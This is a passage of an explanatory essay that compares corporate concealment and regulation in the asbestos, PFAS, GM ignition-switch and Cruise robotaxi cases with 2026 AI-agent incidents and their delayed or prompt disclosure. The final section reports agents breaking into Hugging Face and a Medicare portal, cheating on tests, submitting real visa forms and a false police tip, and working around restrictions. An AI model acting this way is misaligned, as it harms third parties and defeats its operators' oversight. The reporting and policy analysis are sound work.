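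On 19 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge to the ban, from chemical companies that thought it went too far and from unions and health groups that thought it too weak. Judge Engelhardt (2026) explained in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* that none of the challengers had shown standing, meaning a concrete injury that entitled them to sue. The court did not decide whether the ban was lawful. Gelman points out that asbestos already in buildings remains unregulated under this law.

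The European Union had banned nearly all asbestos by 2005, although far fewer victims had sued there than in the United States. A ban therefore did not require proof in an American court of what the companies knew, and such proof was not enough to bring one about quickly.

### PFAS: from a West Virginia farm to a drinking-water limit

PFAS are thousands of long-lasting chemicals found in products such as non-stick pans, waterproof clothing and firefighting foam. 3M made the two most notorious, PFOA and PFOS. In 1951 DuPont began buying PFOA from 3M to make Teflon at a plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia.

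3M found PFAS in its workers' blood in the 1970s. In 1981 it told DuPont that one of these chemicals, PFOA, had caused eye defects in unborn rats. DuPont checked seven babies whose mothers worked with Teflon and found that two had eye defects, but did not tell the EPA. In 1984 it found PFOA in local drinking water and did not tell the residents.

3M told the EPA in 1998 that PFOS was widespread in human blood, and in May 2000 it announced that it would stop making both chemicals. DuPont's files became public because Wilbur Tennant, a farmer whose cattle were dying beside a DuPont landfill, sued the company in 1999. His lawyer, Robert Bilott, obtained about 110,000 pages of the files, and in March 2001 he sent the EPA a 972-page letter with the evidence. DuPont asked a court to stop him from giving information to the government, but the court refused.

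In 2004 DuPont settled with residents near the plant by paying $70 million, installing water filters and funding a panel of independent scientists. By 2012 the panel had used blood samples and medical histories from nearly 70,000 people to find probable links between PFOA and six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer. DuPont and Chemours, a company it had spun off, paid $671 million in 2017 to settle about 3,500 personal injury cases. The largest settlements came in June 2023, when 3M agreed to pay water suppliers at least $10.3 billion. DuPont and two related companies agreed to pay $1.18 billion (Weston, 2026, *EPA withdraws environmental guidelines designed to stop PFAS from entering drinking water*).

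The government's own penalty was much smaller. In 2005 DuPont paid $16.5 million to settle the EPA's complaint that the company had withheld information. The next year the EPA persuaded eight companies to phase out PFOA voluntarily by 2015. The agency issued advisory limits for drinking water in 2009 and 2016, but water suppliers did not have to follow them.

The first binding federal limits on PFAS in drinking water came in April 2024. They allow at most 4 parts per trillion each of PFOA and PFOS, and they also cover four other PFAS, singly or in mixtures. In 2025 the EPA, under a new administration, decided to keep the limits for PFOA and PFOS but drop the others. On 18 May 2026 it proposed dropping those other limits and giving some suppliers two more years, until 2031, to meet the PFOA and PFOS limits. Neither proposal was final by 21 November, according to *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS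 Drinking Water Standards* (Jones, 2026). Water utilities and companies are also challenging the 2024 rule in court, and judges heard arguments on 18 September, according to *PFAS in Drinking Water* (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program).

The EPA is still defending the limits on PFOA and PFOS, the two chemicals at the centre of the scandals. Their notoriety may have made the limits politically harder to drop, but scientists also know more about these two chemicals than about most other PFAS, partly because DuPont had to fund the panel. In August 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the EPA's decision to list both as hazardous substances under the law on cleaning up contaminated sites, according to Pillsbury, a law firm.

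3M reported PFOS to the EPA before any lawsuit exposed it, but after decades of silence, so PFOS is an imperfect example of disclosure to compare with PFOA. Both chemicals got the same federal drinking-water limit on the same day. The countries in the Stockholm Convention, a treaty on long-lasting pollutants that the United States has not ratified, restricted PFOS in 2009 and PFOA in 2019. Exposing DuPont's files does not seem to have made governments act faster on PFOA than on PFOS.

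### General Motors: a switch that disabled the airbags

In 2002 GM began selling small cars with an ignition switch that turned too easily. A knock from the driver's knee could shut off the engine while the car was moving, which also cut power to the steering, brakes and airbags. The engineer in charge, Raymond DeGiorgio, wrote that he was "tired of the switch from hell" and approved it, although he knew it failed GM's specification.

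For years, much of GM's failure was poor judgement. The company's engineers regarded stalling as an inconvenience, and most did not connect it with the airbags. In 2005 they rejected a change to the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car. But some of the hiding had already started. According to the statement of facts GM accepted in its agreement with the Department of Justice, a manager kept the word "stall" out of a 2005 bulletin to dealers to avoid attracting the attention of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. In April 2006 DeGiorgio approved a stronger switch without changing the part number, against normal company practice, so nobody could tell the two versions apart without opening them.

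Engineers found the probable cause of the airbag failures in spring 2012, after using fish-weighing scales from a tackle shop to measure switches in a salvage yard. GM had to report a safety defect within five working days of identifying it, but took about 20 months. During that time it kept the problem out of its formal recall process while assuring NHTSA that the process worked promptly. Prosecutors based their charges on this period, when GM was no longer just slow to detect the defect but was clearly concealing it.

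The matter became public through a lawsuit by the family of Brooke Melton, who died in Georgia in 2010 when her Chevrolet Cobalt lost power. The family's expert X-rayed two switches and saw that GM had changed the part. In April 2013, their lawyer showed DeGiorgio the X-rays, and he denied under oath that he knew of any relevant change. Eight weeks later, a 23-year-old man died in Quebec when his Cobalt's airbag failed to open. GM settled with the Meltons for $5 million that August and in February 2014 began a recall that eventually covered about 2.6 million cars.

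GM's compensation fund paid $594.5 million for 124 deaths and 275 injuries, CNNMoney (2015) reported. GM had acknowledged only 15 deaths. In September 2015 the company admitted to misleading NHTSA and consumers and forfeited $900 million. In return, prosecutors agreed to drop the charges after three years if GM kept to the agreement and accepted an independent monitor. They charged no individuals.

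GM would probably have escaped criminal charges if it had reported the ignition switch defect when it identified it. In March 2010 it recalled the Cobalt for a less dangerous steering fault and was not prosecuted. GM faced a much harsher punishment after its cover-up was exposed, as Volkswagen did in the United States.

### How the vehicle safety bills shrank

Members of Congress proposed several reforms in 2014, but none passed that year. One bill would have published the warnings about possible defects that car companies send to NHTSA. According to the Office of Senator Edward Markey's *In wake of GM recall, Senators introduced legislation to increase transparency*, GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, supported parts of it. Another bill would have charged $3 for every vehicle sold to pay for NHTSA's safety work, and a third would have sent executives to prison for hiding defects.

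Federal law required car companies to report safety defects but did not make it a crime to fail to do so, so prosecutors had to charge GM with fraud and with concealing facts from a regulator. This gap made a strong case for criminal penalties, but in July 2015 a Senate committee voted down such penalties for executives who fail to disclose deadly defects. Consumerist's *Senate Committee Votes Down Several Auto Safety Reforms* (2015) attributes the defeat of several proposals to lobbying by car companies, which circulated papers describing some of the bills as "criminalizing the business of manufacturing."

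In December 2015 Congress put the surviving reforms into a five-year transport law. It raised the maximum civil penalty from $35 million to $105 million, offered rewards to whistleblowers and stopped rental companies from renting out cars with unrepaired defects. For a recall the size of GM's, the new maximum comes to about $40 a car, whereas the European law passed after the Volkswagen scandal allows up to €30,000. The increase also depended on NHTSA first completing a rule on how to set penalties, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Provisions in Five-Year Surface*. In 2017, wider public access to safety information was still a proposal.

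GM's cover-up was not the only cause of these changes. Airbags made by the Japanese supplier Takata were exploding during the same period, which led to the recall of about 42 million vehicles. The two scandals also affected how NHTSA used its existing powers. Grigorian's *2016 Outlook* reports more than $470 million in civil penalties against the industry in 2015. Recalls rose from 16.3 million vehicles and parts in 2013 to 87.5 million in 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Issues with Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards*. Drivers therefore gained more protection than the new law alone gave them.

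### Why the rules were slow or weak

Proof of deceit matters far more to a jury than to a regulator. A jury considering punitive damages wants to know what the company knew and when. An agency that wants to ban a product usually has to show how dangerous it is and what a ban would cost, and Simpson's letter shows neither. This explains much of what happened with asbestos, because the 1989 ban failed on those questions. The 2016 reform only partly removed the obstacle. In September 2026 the Fifth Circuit struck down the EPA's rule on methylene chloride, a solvent, as Bergeson (2026) reports in *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review and Vacates Methylene Chloride*.

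Legal standards also slowed the PFAS limits. Before regulating a chemical in drinking water, the EPA must find that it occurs widely enough and that a limit could meaningfully reduce the risk to health. National testing for PFOA and PFOS did not begin until 2013, 12 years after Bilott's letter, though the law did not require the EPA to wait that long. Legal standards do not explain the GM case well, since NHTSA could already order recalls and Congress could have added criminal penalties at any time.

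Another possibility is that compensation satisfies the demand for justice. GM's fund gives this some support, since all the families offered money for a death accepted it, as did 91% of claimants overall, according to Gulf Times. But the Meltons asked GM to cancel their $5 million settlement and sued again in 2014 because they believed the company had withheld evidence. The bills in Congress also had determined supporters, who lost to the industry's lobbyists.

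Compensation for asbestos victims seems to have competed with regulation for legislators' time. The Senate spent several years on a plan to replace the lawsuits with a $140 billion fund, but the plan failed narrowly in 2006. A bill to ban asbestos passed the Senate the following year but died in the House. Many victims had good reason to remain dissatisfied. Since 1995, the trust that took over Johns-Manville's claims has paid them 10% or less of the agreed value of their claims. In the PFAS litigation, by contrast, the 2004 settlement paid for research that strengthened the case for regulation.

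Lawsuits also direct blame at particular companies. Most of the public anger over the ignition switch fell on GM, which dismissed 15 employees, and this made it easier to treat the concealment as one company's failure. But House Republicans also faulted the regulator, concluding in September 2014 that NHTSA should have found the defect seven years before the recall, according to PBS News' *Safety agency mishandled GM recall, House panel says* (2014). That criticism could have supported strengthening NHTSA, but it also gave opponents a reason not to trust it with more power. Blame for asbestos wasn't concentrated on one company, since claimants sued thousands of them. With PFAS, attention focused on two chemicals more than on one firm. DuPont replaced PFOA with another PFAS, GenX, which later turned up in North Carolina's drinking water. The EPA now wants to drop its limits on GenX and other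 chemicals.

Confidential settlements kept evidence from other victims and from regulators. In 1933 Johns-Manville paid 11 workers $30,000 in total after their lawyer promised not to bring any more cases against it. GM made five confidential settlements over the switch, according to a New York Times report summarised in Gardner Web's *GM Internal Probe Focusing on Legal Department*. Even after the recall, the Meltons' lawyer could not say which executives had known of the defect because the documents were under seal, The Detroit Bureau reported. This secrecy helps explain why exposure took so long, but it explains less of what happened afterwards, because Congress had plenty of evidence against GM when it rejected criminal penalties. Lawsuits also brought the asbestos letters, DuPont's files and GM's altered part to light.

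The harm's slow spread probably mattered in all three cases. Asbestos and PFAS make people ill years after exposure, one at a time and in different places, so politicians have no sudden disaster to respond to. GM's crashes were sudden, but they were scattered over a decade and looked like ordinary accidents. NHTSA later admitted that it had missed trends in its own data. Courts can deal with such harm once a person is ill, but they struggle with risk. In the 2026 asbestos case, firefighters cited data showing that their rate of mesothelioma was twice the general population's, but the court still found their fear of future illness too speculative to let them challenge the rule.

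Political interest can fade quickly after a crisis. In January 2014, a month before the GM recall, David Strickland, a former head of NHTSA, warned that "time is always the enemy" of post-crisis legislation. Senators rejected criminal penalties 17 months after the recall began.

Lawsuits helped to reduce American asbestos use, which fell from about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 to a few hundred tonnes a year by the early 2020s, mostly without a ban. Workplace limits and safer substitutes also contributed, but the fear of lawsuits made asbestos very expensive to sell. Most American manufacturers had abandoned it decades before the EPA's 2024 ban, which made the ban easier to pass and reduced the number of people it could protect.

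## Cruise, 2023: withheld crash footage and a lost robotaxi permit

In October 2023, eight years after General Motors admitted misleading regulators about its ignition switch, California officials accused its driverless-car company, Cruise, of withholding footage of the worst part of a crash. The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, partly because of this omission. Cruise's robotaxi business never recovered, while its competitor Waymo kept operating under much the same rules.

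### The crash

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a street in downtown San Francisco against a red light. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane, and the Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car braked hard but ran her over and stopped with her underneath. It then drove forward about 20 feet, dragging her at up to 7 miles an hour.

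Cruise later said that engineers it hired had traced this second movement to the software. The car had classified the collision as a side impact, so it tried to pull over instead of staying where it was. It also failed to detect that it was already in the outermost lane. It could have gone on for 100 feet but, according to notes by the software engineer Dan Luu, it stopped early because one wheel was spinning against the woman's leg, which the car registered as a faulty sensor.

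A human driver caused the first collision, and Cruise's car could hardly have avoided the second. But the dragging was Cruise's own failure, and its other cars ran the same software.

### What Cruise told reporters

Most of the evidence about the next few hours comes from a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities commission. The company's first press statement, at 12:53 a.m., blamed the Nissan and did not mention the dragging, which its writers apparently did not yet know about. At 3:45 a.m. a Cruise director told colleagues that the car had moved another one or two car lengths after stopping. More than 100 employees attended a 6 a.m. meeting where this was discussed. Senior leaders then considered correcting the press statement and decided not to. One employee described them as "leaning towards not sharing unless we're backed into a corner."

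Communications staff kept showing journalists a 21-second video that ended before the dragging. They also kept saying that the car had come to "a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian," and several news outlets published this. On 5 October a *Forbes* reporter asked Cruise about the dragging, which he had heard about from Aaron Peskin, president of the city's Board of Supervisors. Cruise said it had nothing to add to its original statement. *Forbes* published the story the next day.

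Cruise's public response was a cover-up. Senior communications staff knew the statement was false while their team was still using it, and the company stayed silent to avoid another round of news coverage. The head of communications argued that Cruise had told its regulators everything and owed the press nothing.

### What Cruise told regulators

Cruise had not told its regulators everything. Before a video call with the federal regulator NHTSA on the morning of 3 October, Cruise staff identified the dragging as the "biggest issue" and prepared an answer in case it came up. They planned to play the full 45-second video and wait for questions. But the employee playing it had a poor internet connection at home, and the officials did not see the car move again. Nobody from Cruise told them that it had.

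Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that afternoon, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to hide the dragging from the agency. Yet an hour later it filed a written crash report that left out the dragging, although the form asked for "post-crash details." A second report about a week later also left it out. Cruise included the dragging only in a third report, on 3 November, after General Motors had urged it to.

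The two sides still disagree about how much of the video Cruise showed later that morning at a meeting with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars. The DMV said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees at the meeting said they had played the full video, with glitches, but one agreed with the DMV. An examination of the presenter's computer was inconclusive. Either way, Cruise did not tell the DMV that its car had dragged the woman. According to second-hand accounts, one participant said afterwards that "we dodged a bullet."

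The same afternoon, Cruise showed the full video, this time without glitches, to the city's transport agency, police and fire department, whose officials noticed the dragging and asked about it. So at most, Cruise was keeping quiet about something several public bodies already knew, and the DMV soon heard about it from another agency.

The silence may still have put people in danger. On 3 October, Cruise's engineers asked whether to take the cars off the road until they had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify it. The cars kept driving in California for three weeks, and for part of that time the DMV did not know about the fault.

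### Two grounds for the suspension

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless passenger service and driverless testing. California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) gives two separate grounds for ending the passenger service:

- **Safety.** The department found that the cars were not safe for the public. Driving forward with a person underneath had increased the risk of further injury, and other Cruise cars might do the same.
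- **Misrepresentation.** State rules also let the DMV suspend a company that misrepresents safety information. The department cited Cruise's failure to disclose the second movement on 3 October.

If Cruise had described the dragging in its first phone call, the safety ground would still have applied, but the misrepresentation ground would not. The DMV linked the two, however, by arguing that the omission itself put the public at risk because it kept the department from judging quickly whether the cars were safe. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) also cites two provisions for suspending the testing permit, again one for the car's behaviour and one for the omission. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver on board.

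The DMV did not say which ground mattered more, but some evidence suggests the omission was decisive. The department had the full video by 13 October and waited another 11 days to act. On 16 October its officials told Cruise that the company had misled them, and a highway patrol official said they felt "punked." Even so, a DMV official said that evening that the department wanted to close the matter before moving on to Cruise's plan to expand its fleet. A week later, the governor's office told a Cruise consultant that the department was angry about the video and considering revoking the permits.

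All of this comes from people working for Cruise, who may have found it easier to see the suspension as a dispute over a video than as a judgment on their cars. Eleven days is also a reasonable time for a regulator to study a serious crash.

### Poor leadership or intent to deceive

Cruise hired Quinn Emanuel the day after the suspension. The lawyers collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. In January 2024 they blamed poor leadership, bad judgment, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. They concluded that the evidence so far did not establish that anyone had meant to mislead regulators, which is weaker than finding that nobody had. Employees defended the company by pointing out that Cruise had given NHTSA the full video within hours and shown it to the police.

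The law firm was working for Cruise and General Motors, and it did not interview the officials who said Cruise had misled them. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, notes that the report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but omits those at General Motors. Still, the report included many of the messages that most embarrassed Cruise, so it was not a whitewash. Luu thinks Cruise's behaviour was normal for the technology industry and probably more open than that of most large firms. If so, Cruise's mistake was to treat a safety regulator the way technology companies usually treat outsiders.

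The written crash report was harder to excuse. In November 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. This does not directly contradict Quinn Emanuel's finding, which, as Cruise summarised it, was about the spoken briefings. Prosecutors also accepted that technical problems had cut off the video.

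It is less clear who had this intent. The paralegal who drafted the report said he had not known about the dragging, but he had sent the draft for approval to two lawyers who knew that the car had moved again. No court tested Cruise's admission, because the company made it in a deal to avoid prosecution, but Cruise had now admitted to more than bad communication.

### Small fines and the end of the business

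Cruise's fines were small, totaling about $2.1 million, and were for what the company had failed to report rather than for the dragging itself. The utilities commission, which regulates paid rides, could charge $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which Cruise had withheld information. Cruise first offered $75,000 and then agreed to the maximum of $112,500, Claims Journal (2024) reported. The commission rejected calls for an independent investigation, according to SFist (2024). In September 2024 Cruise agreed in NHTSA's *Consent Order* to pay $1.5 million for leaving the dragging out of two reports, and the criminal fine two months later was $500,000. Cruise also paid the injured woman $8 million.

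Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more. Fortune (2024) reported that the company stopped its driverless service nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars. Vogt resigned, nine other employees left over the affair, and the company cut about a quarter of its staff. In December 2024, General Motors said it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis, after spending more than $10 billion on the company.

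When General Motors gave up on robotaxis, it cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. Cruise had been losing large sums before the crash, so General Motors might have made the same decision even without the suspension. But the suspension had also made the competition harder, because Cruise had spent more than a year without a driverless service while Waymo expanded.

### Few new rules for other companies

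On the day of the suspension, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, again asked the utilities commission to reverse its decision to let robotaxis expand without limit (*City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles*, 2023). The commission did not reverse it. NHTSA made Cruise report regularly on its mileage, software updates and traffic violations for two years, but did not require this of any other company.

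In 2024, California passed a law that lets police issue notices to the operators of driverless cars that break traffic rules, because officers previously had no driver to ticket. That problem and complaints about robotaxis blocking streets and fire engines explain the law better than Cruise's withholding of crash footage does.

The response was weak partly because the important rules already existed. NHTSA had required all driverless-car companies to report crashes since 2021, and the DMV could already suspend a company for misrepresentation. As with Volkswagen in the United States, regulators lacked information more than legal powers. Cruise was also easy to treat as a special case, especially after its managers left.

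### Incidents that California knew about from the start

The closest comparison is an earlier crash involving the same company and regulator. In August 2023, a Cruise robotaxi carrying a passenger collided with a fire engine in San Francisco. The crash became public immediately, and the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while it investigated, a much milder response than the suspension two months later. However, the passenger's injuries were not severe, and a regulator may be less patient with a second serious crash than with the first.

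For comparison, on 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. Another appeared to try to get past highway patrol officers holding back traffic, and a video of it spread widely online. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The DMV's spokesman said in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones. The department had already imposed restrictions after similar incidents in May.

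The spokesman's reasons concerned only how the cars drove, and he did not accuse Waymo of hiding anything. Safety concerns alone can therefore lead the DMV to act, and Cruise would probably have faced some restriction even if it had reported the dragging at once. But Waymo could still carry passengers on city streets. It chose to pause freeway rides elsewhere too, although it had offered them in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

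Concealment may explain why Cruise lost its whole driverless service, but the nature of the fault may also explain it. Waymo's problem was mainly on freeways, while a Cruise car could have dragged somebody on any street. Waymo also said its incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, and by 2026 it had a much longer safety record than Cruise had in 2023.

Together, the August crash and the Waymo restriction make it plausible that the omission turned a partial restriction into a full suspension. One company's experience cannot show how large that effect was, or whether another regulator would have reacted the same way. The DMV did not have to wait for a trial or a new law, which shows how quickly officials can punish concealment when a company needs their permission to operate. Developers can release most AI software, including AI agents, without a comparable permit, so officials who discovered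 that a developer had hidden an incident would have no permit to suspend.

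## AI incidents of 2026 that were disclosed early and late

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each acknowledged that their AI models had broken into or misused other people's computer systems. The models were working as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own using tools such as a web browser. The companies were testing or training the models and had not told them to target these systems.

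The companies disclosed the incidents at very different speeds. OpenAI announced one the day after linking it to its own models. Google confirmed another about two months after learning of it, once a newspaper had the story. These cases allow a rough comparison of prompt and late disclosure, although nobody has shown that any of the late disclosures was a cover-up.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer learned of it | When those affected heard from the developer | When it became public |
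|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 July | 16 July (by Hugging Face), 21 July (by OpenAI) |
| OpenAI and the Medicare portal (Australian time) | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| Google and three companies | May | Late July | Date not published | 18 September |
| Anthropic and US visa forms | May and August | Late September | 8 October | 9 October |
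| Anthropic and the Philadelphia police | 18 July | Late September | 7 October | 9 October |

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face is an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had switched off some of their safeguards. It had meant to keep the models off the internet, but some reached it and compromised part of Hugging Face's systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 700 agents took part, mostly in search of ways to cheat on the test.

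Hugging Face caught the intrusion into its systems, reported it to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an internal alert led OpenAI's staff to one of their own tests. On 20 July, the two companies compared evidence and realised they were probably investigating the same incident. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) published what it called preliminary findings to help other organisations defend themselves.

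This disclosure was the fastest, but OpenAI had little chance of keeping the incident secret. The police already had a complaint, and Hugging Face's investigators had found the address of an OpenAI server. A company that expects others to identify it within days has a strong reason to disclose the incident itself. OpenAI's speed in July therefore doesn't show what it would have done if Hugging Face had noticed nothing.

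OpenAI also had earlier warnings. According to its technical report, an internal team saw agents getting forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June an alert led staff to a test in which agents were misbehaving, but the people on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken over an internal server. They shut it down, and the hacking tests resumed two days later. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incidents did not yet understand the importance of the agents' communication with each other. If so, this was slow detection, in which several people each saw part of the problem.

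Outsiders could not check that explanation. OpenAI had invited two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at its offices, took no payment and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of the agents' work. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to study only the events of 7 to 13 July. OpenAI's own investigation was outside their remit. The company could also remove non-public information from their report, though they said the report noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They could therefore establish what the agents did, but not what OpenAI's staff should have noticed in May and June.

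Disclosing the incident quickly did not end the pressure on OpenAI. Within three days, executives at other AI companies were demanding more details, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided reporters' questions by saying that the company was still investigating, as Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) describes. American lawmakers have been debating stronger controls on AI since the announcement, according to Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*

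OpenAI also reported the incident to the AI Office, the European Union body that oversees the most powerful general-purpose models. OpenAI's disclosure was the quickest of these, but *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) says the office judged the information insufficient and opened an investigation. The office has no known complaint about the speed of the disclosure, but its investigation covers the incident itself.

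### OpenAI and Australia's Medicare portal

About three weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. This happened early on 19 June in Canberra, when it was still 18 June in the United States, and most reports use the US date. The portal held combined figures on health spending and drug subsidies. The government said the agent had not accessed anyone's personal information.

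OpenAI found the breach while reviewing old tests and training runs after the Hugging Face incident. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August but did not tell Australia for another 29 days. It then emailed five paragraphs to an address that Services Australia keeps for cybersecurity tips from the public. It explained the weakness the agent had found and offered a briefing.

The government was also slow. On 23 November it released nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages at the request of Senator Fatima Payman. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to trace the response to the email, which arrived at 2:42 a.m. on Thursday, 10 September. Staff checked the inbox only once a day and did not see it until Friday afternoon. They began testing OpenAI's claim on Monday and confirmed the weakness on Tuesday. The prime minister's office, the country's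 AI Safety Institute and two national cybersecurity offices did not hear about it until nine days after the email. Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relays Guardian reporting.

The breach became public 97 days after it happened. OpenAI took about 54 days to notice it and about 29 more to report it, and the government took the other 14 to tell the public. The government spent some of those 14 days checking the claim, as any agency would have to after an unexpected email from a stranger. But the messages also show that late in the process, government staff wanted to wait and worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before Canberra was ready.

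Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in New York after a phone call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Both men were there to address the United Nations General Assembly. Altman and the heads of other AI companies had just asked the UN to regulate their technology, according to Associated Press' *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). Albanese said he had told Altman of Australia's "extreme concern about this incident." He also said that the company had taken "way too long" to report it and that the way it had done so, by email, was unacceptable.

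His deputy, Richard Marles, was more concerned. He said it was the first known case of an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to the Australian government's systems, and called it a warning about technology developed without safeguards. He accepted that the information was "not particularly sensitive" and compared it to something behind a low fence, but he was worried that the agent had climbed the fence without anyone asking it to.

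Albanese announced an inquiry into whether prosecutors could charge OpenAI with a crime and why Australia's security agencies had missed the breach. The government also set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review by its agencies. It now has a stronger argument for the AI safety law it wants to introduce in 2027, although Information Age's account suggests it was already considering one.

If OpenAI had telephoned Canberra on 12 August, Albanese would have had no reason to complain about a month's silence or a badly addressed email. But Marles's objection and both questions for the inquiry would have been the same. The delay probably made the rebuke harsher and strengthened the case for a duty to report incidents. It is much less clear that the delay led to the inquiry or the plan for a law.

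OpenAI apologised on 29 September and admitted it should have done more to notify the government promptly (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). It said it had wanted to finish investigating and then give the agencies a detailed account, but should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. In July, OpenAI had published preliminary findings about Hugging Face within a day or two, which makes this explanation less convincing.

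### Google and three companies

In May, Google's Gemini model got into the systems of three companies during a hacking exercise run by Irregular, a firm that tests models for several AI developers. *Google's AI hacked three companies in testing* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the exercise's fictional target shared its name with a real company. Irregular had given the model internet access by mistake. Gemini stopped when it identified the companies as real.

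Irregular says it told the AI developers involved in late July. Google said nothing publicly until 18 September, when it confirmed a report in the Wall Street Journal. Heather Adkins, a Google vice president for security, said her team had contacted the affected companies and had worked with Irregular on changes to its tests. Irregular said it had fixed the known problems weeks earlier. Neither statement explains why Google waited to tell the public.

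Anthropic had a similar incident but announced it in late July, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. It also involved three organisations and cybersecurity tests, and Irregular says the flaws behind the Gemini incident had led to incidents with other developers' models too. These two incidents are the fairest comparison among those of 2026, because the harm and the victims were alike and Google waited about seven weeks longer to disclose. Neither disclosure seems to have led to its own official inquiry. The press coverage embarrassed Google, but the extra weeks of silence apparently made little political difference when the harm was small and fell on private companies.

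### Anthropic, the visa forms and the police tip

The incidents that drew the strongest reaction from the US government did not require Anthropic's models to break into anything. In one, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form, a visa application, on the State Department's website and submitted it once in May and 19 times in August. All 20 applications were incomplete, and the department processed none of them.

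In the other incident, on 18 July, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam and never reached the police. Anthropic blamed most of these incidents on what it calls persistence, in which a model that can't complete a task works around a restriction instead of stopping. The company said it was changing its training to make this less likely.

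Anthropic discovered both incidents in late September and reported them within about two weeks. The police said that companies must stop their systems from sending false information to investigators working for grieving families. They also criticised Anthropic for taking roughly two months to detect and report the tip, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. Most of that time passed before Anthropic detected the tip.

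On 9 October, the day Anthropic published its report, the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, demanded that all developers of advanced AI disclose incidents immediately. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) prints the task force's full statement, which condemned the "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government systems and warned that "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility" would not be tolerated.

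The task force said it had told Anthropic to be fully open with the public and the affected agencies. Anthropic published its report late that day, so it is hard to say how much of its openness was voluntary. But the White House had learned of the incidents from Anthropic, and the task force did not accuse the company of hiding them. The task force called disclosure "not optional" but did not say what would happen to a company that kept quiet. It could cite only a memorandum of understanding that the companies had agreed to, not a law.

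### The federal guidance

The task force held its first formal meeting a few days later. It put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a way for AI developers to report incidents to federal officials. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on preparing for and responding to incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. The three agencies are unlikely to have written it in a few days, so Anthropic's disclosure probably affected the guidance's timing more than its content.

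The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that defeat the limits or human oversight its operator has set. An incident can count even if it affects nobody outside the company. If somebody else tricks the agent into misbehaving, that trickery does not count as the main cause of a control incident. The guidance also covers near-misses, which are events that created a foreseeable risk of a control incident but did not become one. It advises companies to keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, preserve evidence and find the root cause before restarting a system.

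Hoefer argues that such detailed records help prevent the next incident but also help a plaintiff or prosecutor, because a candid report shows what failed and when engineers knew about it. Much of the evidence in the Volkswagen and General Motors cases was of this kind. A company that expects its report to be used as evidence against it may investigate less thoroughly or write less down, which would make it harder for officials to tell a slow investigation from a cover-up.

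### How far the delays were concealment

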